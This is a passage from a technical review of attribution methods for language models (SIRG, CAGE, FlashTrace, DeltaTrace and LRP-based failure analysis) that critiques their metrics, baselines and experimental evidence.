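Hu, Li and colleagues attribute the decline at $k = 20$ to weak sources. They suggest that the classifier mistakes a conflict with an unimportant sentence for a hallucination. If this is right, selecting sources by relevance helps because it excludes such sentences. But the decline in recall is only three answers, and each setting required training a new classifier, which alone can change the results by a few answers.

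A graph-based detector can be strong without using the internals of the model that wrote the answer. *SiGHT*, a detector from 2026, builds graphs of the relations between words in the texts and classifies them with a neural network. It has about 30,000 parameters and takes 0.342 seconds per answer. According to its abstract, it is competitive with the best detectors on tests that include RAGTruth's questions. SIRG would need to outperform graphs of this kind, or AlignScore alone, to show that relevance adds information beyond what is in the text.

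SIRG could still be useful for explaining a verdict. A reader who sees that a fragment failed can look up its sources and check them, which is easier than rereading the documents. For that purpose, the sources should be those the model actually used, even if detection would work without them.

### The test of faithfulness

Hu, Li and colleagues tested the edges with the adding and pruning procedures that Bakish and colleagues had used for positional relevance, but added and removed fragments instead of single tokens. They did this in ten steps on 100 RAGTruth samples with Llama-2-7B, then measured how likely the model was to produce the target fragment and how far its output had moved from the original.

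Restoring the most relevant fragments caused the largest changes. Hiding them also had a large effect, while hiding the least relevant fragments had little. Both orders did better than a random order. This test is the paper's best evidence of faithfulness because it measures effects in the model that generated the answer and doesn't rely on AlignScore.

A random order is a weak baseline. A model probably needs the passage that mentions sesame milk to reproduce a sentence about it, so ranking the fragments by the number of words they share with the answer might also beat a random order. Attention weights, gradient times input or embedding similarity would be more informative baselines. Hu, Li and colleagues list a comparison of fragment-level attribution methods as future work.

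They also show the results only as curves. For a quantitative comparison, they refer readers to Bakish and colleagues, whose numbers come from ranking single tokens on other tasks. Those results can't show how well a maximum over fragments works, or whether the word filter improves the ranking.

The test could settle some of these questions with little extra work. One could rank the sources with and without the filter, and with a sum or an average in place of the maximum, then compare the areas under the curves. If the filter removes noise, as Hu, Li and colleagues argue, the filtered ranking should place the influential fragments higher. The curves would still test only the order of the sources, so squaring every edge score would not change them.

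The paper's claim that the graph is "faithful" also relies on a stronger premise than the test supports. Hu, Li and colleagues argue that the graph reflects the model's internal reasoning because LRP uses the model's own parameters and conserves relevance. But AttnLRP's softmax rule already loses relevance, and taking the maximum then discards most of what is left. Using the model's parameters doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since gradient times input also uses them and performs poorly in several tests.

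### The cost of one backward pass per token

SIRG computes a separate relevance vector for every token of the answer. Hu, Li and colleagues name the time this takes as a limitation but don't give a figure. LRP4RAG's backward pass took 0.131 seconds per token, and at that speed a 100-token answer would need about 13 seconds. AlignScore is much faster, averaging about 45 milliseconds per check when the model is already in memory, according to NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration*, a guide to using it as a fact checker.

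Much of SIRG's computation looks avoidable. It discards the vectors of linking tokens, so it doesn't need to compute them. It could save even more by combining the content words of each fragment into one backward pass, because every LRP rule is linear in the relevance it receives when the forward pass is fixed. Doubling the incoming relevance doubles the outgoing relevance, and adding two sets of relevances before the backward pass gives the same result as adding them afterward. A single backward pass that starts from all the tokens' logits, each with the appropriate weight, therefore gives the average of their vectors.

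SIRG averages over the content words before it takes the maximum, so this shortcut gives exactly the same edges. An answer of 100 tokens in five fragments would need five backward passes instead of 100. Each pass would have to cover all the text up to the end of its fragment, so it would need to keep more activations in memory than a pass for a single token near the start. Hu, Li and colleagues plan to speed up the calculation by working with fragments, but they don't describe how.

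### Paths through the graph

SIRG builds a graph but uses it only to look up the direct sources of each answer fragment. The classifier receives each fragment with those sources, and the final verdict depends on how many fragments fail, not on how they are connected.

Suppose a document gives an oven temperature, the first fragment of the answer repeats it, and the second fragment says to bake the scones at that temperature. The first fragment may be the second's strongest source, and the adaptive rule could then drop the document as a source for the second. The graph would still contain a path from the document to the second fragment through the first, but SIRG doesn't follow such paths. If the first fragment misstated the temperature, the second would still match its source and pass. With $\alpha$ above one half, the whole answer would then pass, even if SIRG detected the error in the first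 fragment.

Hu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores these multi-hop dependencies and the way errors spread along them. They suggest using a graph neural network, which passes information between connected nodes. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses such a network to classify attribution graphs by their structure alone. It reports that correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected graphs, while unfaithful ones have fragmented graphs. This classifier has no access to the text and can't compare the answer with the documents, so its accuracy would be a cleaner test of whether the graph itself contains information about errors.

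## CAGE: following influence through earlier generated text

CAGE (context attribution via graph explanations) follows influence along whole paths, from the prompt through text the model has already written to the answer, whereas SIRG looks up only the direct sources of each passage. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) shows how to build a graph of these influences from the scores of any attribution method. In the paper's deletion tests, CAGE always did better than using the same scores directly, though it is less clear that following paths is the reason.

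### What direct scores miss

Suppose a prompt is "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 apples. She eats 5 apples. How many are left?" and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7." The model can use the 12 it has already written to produce the 7. The 3 and the 4 may then get little direct credit for the 7, even though they determined the 12.

The usual way to explain an answer loses this connection. It scores each answer token against all earlier tokens, discards the scores of generated tokens and adds up the scores of prompt tokens. Walker and Ewetz call this row attribution. In the example, it would attribute the 7 mainly to the 5.

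The discarded share can be large. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, had Qwen 3 8B answer a retrieval question directly and then with written reasoning. The prompt received 19 percent of the attribution for the direct answer and 7 percent with reasoning, but this pilot used a single example. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to 120 short answers and found that, on average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the attribution and the question received 25 percent. Nguyen warns against concluding from such scores that the prompt didn't matter. These scores explain one token given the text before it, not how the prompt shaped the answer.

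### Adding up the paths

CAGE first scores how much each generated token is influenced by every earlier token, both prompt and generated. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each generated token's scores by their sum. In the resulting matrix $A$, $A_{ij}$ is the share of the influence on token $i$ that comes from the earlier token $j$. The rows for prompt tokens are zero, and every other row sums to 1.

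The influence along a path is the product of its edges. Squaring $A$ gives the total over all paths with two edges, cubing it gives the total for three edges, and so on. CAGE adds up all of these:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because tokens depend only on earlier tokens, so no path can loop.

Take two prompt tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and two generated tokens, $g_1$ and $g_2$. Suppose that $g_1$ depends on the prompt tokens by 0.9 and 0.1, and that $g_2$ depends on $p_1$, $p_2$ and $g_1$ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With the tokens in the order $p_1, p_2, g_1, g_2$,

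$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.73 & 0.27 & 0.7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$p_2$ has a higher direct score for $g_2$ (0.2) than $p_1$ does (0.1). But $p_1$ also influences $g_2$ through $g_1$, which adds 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and brings its total to 0.73. The same route adds only 0.07 to $p_2$, for a total of 0.27. The two totals sum to 1, as the prompt's totals always do in CAGE.

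Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for a single row, $A_{\tau,:} + \sum_i A_{\tau,i}A_{i,:}$. Taken literally, it covers only paths with one or two edges, so it matches the matrix formula here but not for longer chains of reasoning.

### Models, tasks and gains

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on the 3B and 8B versions of Llama 3 and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen 3. They worked with sentences instead of tokens, so the nodes of the graphs in their experiments are sentences. There were three tasks:

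- Facts: the prompt lists nine claims from Wikipedia and asks the model to repeat three of them. The attribution explains two of the three.
- Math: word problems with the distractor "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. The attribution explains the final answer.
- MorehopQA: questions that combine several facts and then add a further step, such as counting letters in a film director's first name.

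The five base methods do not include LRP. Two use integrated gradients, and one of these multiplies them by attention weights. The other three change or remove parts of the context. Perturbation replaces a sentence with end-of-text tokens, ReAGent replaces it with text from another model, and context length probing (CLP) measures changes in the whole distribution over next tokens.

The table compares direct and CAGE scores for Qwen 3 4B on the math problems. Coverage is the share of the real sentences that receive a suitable amount of attribution, so higher is better. RISE is the area under the perturbation curve obtained by deleting the highest-scoring sentences first, so lower is better.

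| Base method | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE | RISE, direct | RISE, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.382 | 0.414 | 0.310 | 0.297 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.353 | 0.378 | 0.315 | 0.302 |
| CLP | 0.368 | 0.456 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| ReAGent | 0.196 | 0.458 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Perturbation | 0.191 | 0.442 | 0.238 | 0.184 |

The paper's headline gains, 40 percent on average and up to 134 percent, apply only to coverage on the math problems. They also depend heavily on the base method. Averaged over the four models, coverage rose about 87 percent for ReAGent and perturbation, but only about 6 percent for the two methods based on integrated gradients.

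Coverage is a poor measure in any case. With $n$ real sentences, a sentence counts as covered if its share of the attribution is between $0.5/n$ and $1.5/n$. Suppose a prompt alternates three real sentences with three distractors. If an attribution gives all six the same score, each gets one sixth, which is just enough for a real sentence to count as covered. Coverage is then perfect, even though the attribution doesn't distinguish the real sentences from the distractors. Coverage favors even scores, and adding up many paths may simply even them out.

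The deletion tests are better evidence because they involve the model. Walker and Ewetz used RISE and a variant called MAS, which adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the drops in probability. CAGE improved on direct scores in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11 percent on Facts and MorehopQA and 16 percent on the math problems.

### What the deletion test rewards

The deletion test removes prompt sentences but keeps the model's original output and measures how probable it still is. For an output of two tokens, the log-probability is

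$$\log p(g_1, g_2 \mid \text{prompt}) = \log p(g_1 \mid \text{prompt}) + \log p(g_2 \mid \text{prompt}, g_1)$$

Deleting $p_1$ may make $g_1$ less probable, but $g_1$ stays in the text while the model scores $g_2$. The test therefore doesn't measure the influence of $p_1$ on $g_2$ through changes to $g_1$, which is the influence CAGE adds. Nguyen points out that generating a new output after the deletion would answer a different question.

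A simpler method that would fit this test is to add up the direct prompt scores of all generated tokens, including those in the reasoning. In the four-token example, this gives $p_1$ a score of 1.0 and $p_2$ a score of 0.3, or 77 and 23 percent of the total, close to CAGE's 73 and 27 percent. CAGE's advantage could therefore come from counting the prompt's influence on the reasoning text, which direct scores for the final sentence leave out.

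This explanation assumes that the test measures the probability of the whole output, but Walker and Ewetz don't make clear whether it does. If it measured only the explained sentence, direct perturbation scores should be hard to beat, because they come from deleting the same sentences and measuring the same probability. CAGE's consistent lead over them suggests that the test covered the reasoning too. The paper has no baseline that adds up direct scores over the whole output.

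### Dropping negative scores

Setting negative scores to zero hides evidence against a token and also some evidence for it. Suppose a prompt token makes $g_1$ less likely and $g_1$ makes $g_2$ less likely. The prompt token then indirectly supports $g_2$ by suppressing $g_1$. If both signed edges are −0.5, the path contributes 0.25, but CAGE sets both edges to zero and so omits this contribution.

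Walker and Ewetz argue that negative edges make signs flip along a path and cause influences to cancel, but in this case the flip is correct. They cite LRP as a precedent for suppressing negative signals, but only the versions of LRP that favor positive contributions do this. The epsilon rule and AttnLRP keep the signs.

Their ablation tested CAGE without its constraints on 100 MorehopQA questions. The table shows RISE, where lower is better:

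| Version | Qwen 3 8B, perturbation | Qwen 3 14B, perturbation | Qwen 3 8B, attention × integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | 0.241 | 0.179 | 0.364 |
| CAGE | 0.186 | 0.139 | 0.351 |
| CAGE without normalization | 0.212 | 0.183 | 0.346 |
| CAGE with neither constraint | 0.214 | 0.180 | 0.354 |

Walker and Ewetz conclude that relaxing either constraint consistently makes the results worse. For perturbation, normalization clearly matters, and without it CAGE is no better than direct scores on the 14B model. For attention times integrated gradients, however, removing normalization slightly improved the result. Allowing negative scores as well as removing normalization makes little further difference in any column. The ablation doesn't include a version that keeps the signs and divides each row by the sum of its absolute values, which would limit the size of the scores without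 discarding evidence against a token.

### Hiding the strength of an influence

Normalization helps perturbation scores because it makes their products along a path interpretable. If deleting one sentence lowers a log-probability by 5 and the next edge on the path is also 5, their product is 25, which isn't a change in any log-probability. Normalization converts the scores to shares, and multiplying two shares gives another share.

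But shares don't show how strong an influence is. If the raw scores for $g_1$ were 0.009 and 0.001 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, normalization would produce the same row, and $p_1$ would still get 0.73 of the credit for $g_2$. A word that completes a set phrase may hardly depend on the prompt, but CAGE still passes all of the word's credit back to the prompt. CAGE's graph, like SIRG's, has no node for the model's weights, so it credits an invented fact entirely to the prompt.

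*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, which keeps more of this information. It adds up paths through the written reasoning of models that process images and text. VTRACE still drops negative scores, but it divides the whole matrix by its largest entry instead of normalizing each row, and multiplies every edge by a constant that sets how much long paths count. With the weak scores for $g_1$ and a constant of 1, the path sums for $g_2$ would be about 0.16 for $p_1$ and 0.29 for $p_2$, so $p_2$ would stay ahead. In one of the paper's examples, an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct scores, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd when all paths were summed.

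### Passing influence on in proportion

Multiplying edge weights assumes that a sentence passes on the influence of its sources in the same proportions to everything that depends on it. Suppose the model writes "Anna has 12 apples and Ben has 9 pears", drawing equally on a prompt sentence about Anna and one about Ben. The next generated sentence gives the number of bags Anna can fill, and its dependence on the previous sentence has a weight of 0.8. CAGE then assigns the prompt sentence about Ben 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the credit for the number of bags, although changing the number of pears would not change that result. A similar error occurred in ALTI-Logit, which credited "cabinet" for whatever a mixed hidden state contributed.

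Using single tokens would reduce this problem but take more computation, and their influence isn't proportional to the evidence for them either. Removing half the evidence for "12" might still leave the model writing "12", so that nothing later changes, or it might make the model write "7", which could change the whole answer.

### Cheaper attribution for long outputs

Filling in CAGE's matrix takes much longer than applying its formula, because every generated token or sentence needs a separate attribution. At the speed of LRP4RAG's backward pass, attributing 5,000 tokens would take about 11 minutes. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by working with larger units of reasoning, so the number of forward passes grows only in proportion to the number of units.

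FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, instead scores a whole span of tokens at once. It builds on information flow routes (IFR), which measures how much of a hidden state would disappear without a source's contribution:

$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1\big)$$

Here $y$ is the hidden state, $z$ is the contribution, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. When several tokens attend to the same source, they use the same value vector with different weights, so FlashTrace adds the weights first and processes the vector once.

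It then moves backward in hops. The first pass explains the answer and gives each reasoning token a score. The next pass explains all the reasoning tokens together, weighted by those scores. In the four-token example, the first pass gives 0.1 and 0.2 to the two prompt tokens and 0.7 to $g_1$. One hop divides the 0.7 between the prompt tokens as 0.63 and 0.07, so their totals are 0.73 and 0.27, the same as in CAGE. In longer chains, stopping after a few hops leaves out the longest paths.

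For 5,000 generated tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for IFR. Pan and colleagues also ran IFR token by token through all the reasoning, which they describe as similar to CAGE. The table gives the results for Qwen 3 8B on MorehopQA:

| Method | RISE | MAS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, direct | 0.286 | 0.458 | – |
| IFR, direct | 0.146 | 0.228 | – |
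| IFR through all reasoning tokens | 0.116 | 0.193 | 11.2 |
| FlashTrace, no hops | 0.127 | 0.209 | – |
| FlashTrace, one hop | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.72 |
| FlashTrace, three hops | 0.133 | 0.209 | – |

FlashTrace is about 16 times as fast as the full version and slightly less faithful. Pan and colleagues write that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness, but faithfulness barely changes in their figures. FlashTrace's advantage over direct IFR must therefore come from scoring the answer as one span.

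The full version does improve on direct IFR, which is some evidence that following paths also helps with a base method that Walker and Ewetz didn't use. But this test measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, while the direct methods explained only the answer, so they had the same disadvantage as the direct scores in the tests of CAGE.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does well on this test without following any paths through generated tokens. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen prompt tokens masked, keeping the response fixed. One backward pass then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. Each step of the pass uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input between the two runs, instead of the slope at one point. For a product, it uses each factor's average over the two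 runs. If both factors are zero in the masked run, this reduces to AttnLRP's equal split.

*DeltaTrace*'s scores keep their signs and add up to the measured difference, so they avoid two of CAGE's losses. It has a RISE of 0.070 on MorehopQA, against FlashTrace's 0.128, and the best score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. It takes 11.4 seconds for 16 examples, about as long as FlashTrace with one hop, which takes 12.2 seconds. The test measures the log-probability of the whole response, which is also *DeltaTrace*'s target, so *DeltaTrace* has an advantage. It can't show which reasoning step carried a prompt token's influence to the answer.

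AttnLRP may find the evidence behind long reasoning despite its poor deletion scores. In one task, the model follows a value through a chain of four variable assignments hidden in a long passage. Pan and colleagues found only 23 percent of the relevant text among AttnLRP's top-ranked tenth of the input. Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the passage and found 71 percent, slightly more than the 68 percent for FlashTrace with three hops. The results may differ because AttnLRP assigned much of its relevance to the question or other text outside the passage.

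LRP could also work in hops, with one backward pass per hop. As with the shortcut for SIRG, each pass could start from all the reasoning tokens at once, weighting each by the relevance it received in the previous hop. This would take a few passes instead of thousands, but it would rule out CAGE's normalization and its treatment of negative scores, because both require a separate set of scores for each token.

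## Tracing wrong answers through the layers of a model

CAGE's graphs use passages of text as nodes, so they can't show what happens inside a model as it chooses a single token. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (April 2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues built graphs with hidden states as nodes and used AttnLRP to study wrong answers on four standard benchmarks. Outside mathematics, token scores alone seemed to explain most of the failures they analyzed. But they could analyze only 17 to 41 percent of the failures on each benchmark, and the explanations depend on how people read the heatmaps and graphs.

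### Comparing a wrong token with a right one

The same wrong answer can have different causes. The model may give too little weight to an instruction or too much to irrelevant text, or it may have a learned preference that overrides both. To tell these apart, Tan and colleagues look for the first wrong token in each answer and for an alternative that would have put the answer back on course. They then attribute the difference between the two logits:

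$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{alternative})$$

As in the grammar benchmark, anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Positive relevance supports the wrong token, and negative relevance supports the alternative. The study keeps only cases with a logit difference above 1, where the model assigns the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the alternative. Smaller differences are less reliable because numerical precision alone can shift them by about 0.5.

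Four large language models each propose which token in a wrong answer is the first error. Where at least two agree, people check the proposed token and correct the choice if necessary. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models agreed exactly on 56 to 74 percent of the wrong answers, and to within three tokens on 87 to 89 percent.

The alternative is the highest-ranked suitable token among the failing model's ten most likely tokens. If none is suitable, the annotators check a larger model's top ten, and if none of those is suitable either, they supply a token themselves. According to the main text, the alternative must lead to a correct answer when it replaces the wrong token. The detailed procedure in the appendix requires only a token that would "plausibly" lead to a better continuation.

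| Benchmark | Task | Model that failed | Average input, in tokens | Failures | Share with a clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Using tools as an agent | Qwen3-4B | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Solving math problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds of the failures were excluded because the annotators found no suitable alternative. On EvalPlus, the most common obstacle was finding the first wrong token, perhaps because a program can be badly designed without any single token being wrong. The remaining cases are therefore those in which one token made the difference between success and failure. Failures that build up over many steps are mostly missing, though they may be common in the long reasoning of current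 models. The study used small models and turned off their thinking mode except on GAIA2, so on the other benchmarks any reasoning they wrote was part of the answer.

### From scores to a graph

One backward pass from the logit difference assigns every hidden state a relevance, the sum of the relevances of its coordinates. These hidden states, one for each token position at each layer, are the nodes of the graph. The pass doesn't record how much relevance each node received from each node in the layer above, so computing the edges takes further passes.

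Take a hidden state $h'_j$ in one layer, and let $g_j$ be its gradient from the first pass, modified by the AttnLRP rules. The product $h'_j \cdot g_j$ is the node's relevance. Holding $g_j$ constant and passing this relevance back to a lower layer gives the edge from position $i$ in that layer:

$$A_{ji} = \sum_k h_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial\,(h'_j \cdot g_j)}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

Here $h_{i,k}$ is coordinate $k$ of the lower hidden state. Processing one node at a time would take 1,000 backward passes for each pair of layers on a 1,000-token prompt. Tan and colleagues reduce the number of passes with a technique from *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for another kind of graph. They process several copies of the prompt together and start the backward pass from a different node in each copy. With eight copies, they need 125 passes instead of 1,000.

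On a 252-token prompt, using 16 copies cut the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds. The gain shrinks as prompts get longer. At 1,508 tokens, eight copies cut the time from 6.23 to 2.67 seconds, but 16 copies took longer than eight. The paper doesn't report timings for prompts as long as those in GAIA2. With eight copies, those prompts would still need about 1,550 passes per pair of layers if every node stayed in the graph.

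The method removes many nodes, starting with those whose relevance is below 0.01 in absolute value. For each pair of layers, it then keeps the largest edges until they account for 85 percent of the total absolute relevance. Finally, it removes everything that has no path to the prediction.

Adding up relevance across a hidden state's coordinates can hide important nodes. If one coordinate has a relevance of 5 and another has −5, the node's total is zero and it disappears from the graph, although both may have mattered. Keeping the coordinates separate would avoid this, but Tan and colleagues leave that to future work because it often takes too much computation for long prompts.

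### Setting aside the first token

Many attention heads put a large weight on the first token of the input, whatever the text is about. Such a token is called an attention sink. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. The first token can then receive far more relevance than any word in the prompt. The warning on the LXT page about skewed attributions concerns the Qwen 3 models, which this study uses.

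Tan and colleagues therefore exclude the first token and other special tokens, such as the markers around each speaker's turn, when scaling their heatmaps. Suppose the first token has a relevance of 20, "commas" has −2 and "halls" has 1. Dividing by the largest absolute score gives the two words −0.1 and 0.05, which would be nearly invisible. Without the first token, they get −1 and 0.5.

A heatmap that omits the first token can hide part of the explanation for a wrong answer. The omission is reasonable in one respect. Nothing comes before the first token, so its hidden states are the same in every prompt that starts with it and contain no information about the rest. But how much other positions attend to it depends on the prompt. In one MATH case, the graph traced the wrong token mainly to the first token and hardly at all to the preceding solution steps. Tan and colleagues interpret this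 as a built-in preference that overrode the reasoning.

Special tokens later in the prompt are harder to dismiss, because they can contain information about everything before them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku can store candidate rhymes for the next line of a poem at the line break before it. It also reports that signs of a harmful request often appear at the line breaks after the user's message. If a model stores a summary of an instruction at the marker that ends the user's turn, leaving that marker out of the analysis could make it look as if the model ignored the instruction.

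### The comma and the word "First"

One IFEval prompt asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B begins with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma where it could have written "and". The word "commas" in the prompt is a reason not to write one, so it should have negative relevance for the comma. Its relevance is negative in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the smaller model gave the instruction too little weight.

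The paper's appendix describes the same case differently. It says that AttnLRP assigns more importance to "not allowed" and "commas" than a plain gradient does, and presents this as an advantage of AttnLRP. The two descriptions are most consistent if the relevance of "commas" is positive. In that case, the model didn't ignore the word, and its presence made a comma more likely in the output. Replacing "commas" with a neutral word would help to settle this. The logit difference should hardly change if the model ignored the word, and fall if the word made a comma more likely.

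In the second example, the heatmap is not enough to explain the error. The prompt asks for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and tells the model to repeat the request before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeats it correctly and should then open the first name with "<<". Instead it writes "First", the next word of the prompt, apparently because it is still copying. The logit difference is 5.25, so the model assigns "First" about 190 times the probability of "<<".

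In the heatmap, "First" has a large positive relevance, while "<<" and "brackets" have substantial negative ones. The heatmap doesn't show why the preference was so strong. In the graph, the relevance of "First" and "<<" grows at similar rates in the lower layers. At layer 16, the relevance of "<<" jumps in size from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtakes that of "First", as relevance from earlier words such as "brackets" joins it. "First" then contributes heavily to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, and "<<" at layers 22 and 24, but the total contribution from "First" is larger.

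The evidence for "First" was likely to outweigh the rest in that last step, because the graph divides up a logit difference that favored "First". The graph is useful because it identifies three layers where removing one token's contribution should change the answer. It doesn't show why those layers read from "First", however. AttnLRP sends relevance through both keys and values, but each edge adds the two together, so a reader can't tell whether "First" attracted the model's attention, supplied the word to copy, or both.

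### How many failures have an explanation

Tan and colleagues sort the cases into those that the input scores explain, those that only the graph explains, and those that neither explains. The input scores explained most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. On MATH, a substantial share remained unexplained even with the graph. For example, after writing that 1.0175 to the 20th power is about 1.4, Qwen3-0.6B gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. Every digit of the problem matters in this calculation, so a list of relevant tokens does little to show where it went wrong.

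An appendix covers 57 cases from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2. The input scores explained 34 of them, and the other 23 went on to graph analysis. In a nearly identical sample of 56 cases from the first round of labeling, the scores or the graph explained 35. This suggests the graph explained only a few cases that the scores did not, although some labels changed later.

The annotators' agreement tables show how uncertain these categories are. Two people labeled each case separately, discussed their criteria, and then labeled a second set of EvalPlus cases:

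| Benchmark and round | Cases | Agreement on which method explained the case | Cases with an explanation | Agreement on the type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, before discussion | 21 | 71.4% | 18 | 38.9% |
| MATH, before discussion | 16 | 50.0% | 5 | 40.0% |
| EvalPlus, before discussion | 19 | 47.4% | 12 | 58.3% |
| EvalPlus, after discussion | 34 | 88.2% | 24 | 83.3% |

Initial agreement on the type of failure was poor, since random labels would agree about a third of the time with three categories. Agreement was much better after the discussion, but the paper reports this only for EvalPlus. Outsiders can't relabel the cases because Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, the code for the study, doesn't include the prompts or the models' answers.

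If these samples are typical, the study found an explanation for about 18 percent of all IFEval failures, 14 percent of EvalPlus failures and 13 percent of MATH failures. The rest either had no clean pair or remained unexplained. The method could still be useful for diagnosing errors at those rates, but it probably won't explain most of them.

The types of failure were too little relevance on important tokens, too much on unimportant ones, or both. The first was the most common on all four benchmarks. Annotators have to decide how much relevance a token ought to have, so these labels can reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness. For example, one EvalPlus task asks for the even digits between $a$ and $b$ in either order, so the loop should start from the smaller number. Qwen3-0.6B starts it from $a$, and the "(a" in the function's first line has high relevance. The paper calls that token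 irrelevant, even though a correct program also needs $a$.

A high score on an unimportant token could also be an error in the attribution. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested seven popular attribution methods by hiding relevant text in a long, irrelevant context. They found that the methods often credit the irrelevant text, and that the problem grows with prompt length. This matters most for GAIA2, where prompts average more than 12,000 tokens and too much relevance on unimportant tokens was a common diagnosis.

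### What the layers have in common

Tan and colleagues also looked for patterns in the graphs of the 23 cases that the input scores didn't explain. At each layer, they divided the final position's relevance into a part from the first token, a part from other tokens and a remainder they call "self bias". The remainder was largest in the early layers, the part from other tokens peaked in the middle, and the first token's share grew toward the end. The largest changes usually came in layers 20 to 26 of 28, so they recommend intervening in the last six to eight layers.

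The name "self bias" is misleading. According to the published formula, the remainder includes whatever the final position carries forward from its own previous layer. By layer 20, this can include information the position took from the prompt at layer 10, so a large remainder is not evidence of a built-in preference. The published numbers also don't fit the definition. In the paper's MATH example, the three parts for Qwen3-0.6B add up to 0.219, but the total is 0.693.

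### Masking the top tokens

The best evidence that the scores are faithful comes from an experiment on 60 failures. Tan and colleagues masked input tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens when they ranked tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient. Masking changed the model's first choice in all 60 cases with either version of LRP, and in 58 with the gradient.

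Both versions of LRP therefore find influential tokens faster than the gradient does. But the paper counts a case as fixed when the wrong token is no longer the top prediction, even if another wrong token replaces it. The paper also doesn't compare these results with masking random tokens. Removing any two content words might change the next token fairly often on a 54-token prompt, but probably not on GAIA2, so separate results for each benchmark would help.

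Tan and colleagues suggest using the scores to find the parts of a prompt that need rewriting. Masking shows that a token with a high positive score pushed the model toward the error, but it can't confirm the most common diagnosis, that an important token had too little influence. Testing that would require strengthening the token, for example by repeating the instruction or amplifying the token's hidden state, and checking whether the model then gets the answer right.

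### Larger models and later checkpoints

The study also ran Qwen3-0.6B's IFEval failures through the 1.7B and 4B versions. The larger models corrected most of the errors, and the logit differences fell in most cases. The relevance of the instructions was not negative in the smallest model but became clearly negative in the larger ones. When an error remained, the scores hardly changed with model size. The paper takes these results as evidence that larger models improve for the right reason.

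Part of this shift is arithmetic. The scores sum to the logit difference, though only approximately under AttnLRP, so they tend to become negative when a model starts to prefer the right token. The selection of cases also contributes. The smallest model strongly preferred the wrong token in all of them, so almost any other model would have a smaller difference on average, even if it were no better overall. The further improvement from 1.7B to 4B is stronger evidence, as is the finding that the instructions gained influence.

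A second experiment followed Olmo-3-7B-Think through its later training. It used failures from step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The largest change in relevance came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and another came between steps 8,000 and 10,000. In both, the main change was that the task description and the answer so far supported the error less. The relevance of the instructions fell more steadily. Training on pairs of better and worse answers further reduced the relevance of all three. Reinforcement learning had less effect, possibly because many of the errors were already gone. This experiment has the same selection problem, because all the cases were failures at the first checkpoint.

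### Graphs built from learned features

A node in these graphs identifies a token and a layer, such as "First" at layer 16, but not what information the hidden state contains there. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which use learned features as nodes instead. An extra network called a transcoder learns to reproduce the output of the feed-forward blocks from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at texts that activate it, so a node can stand for something like "Texas".

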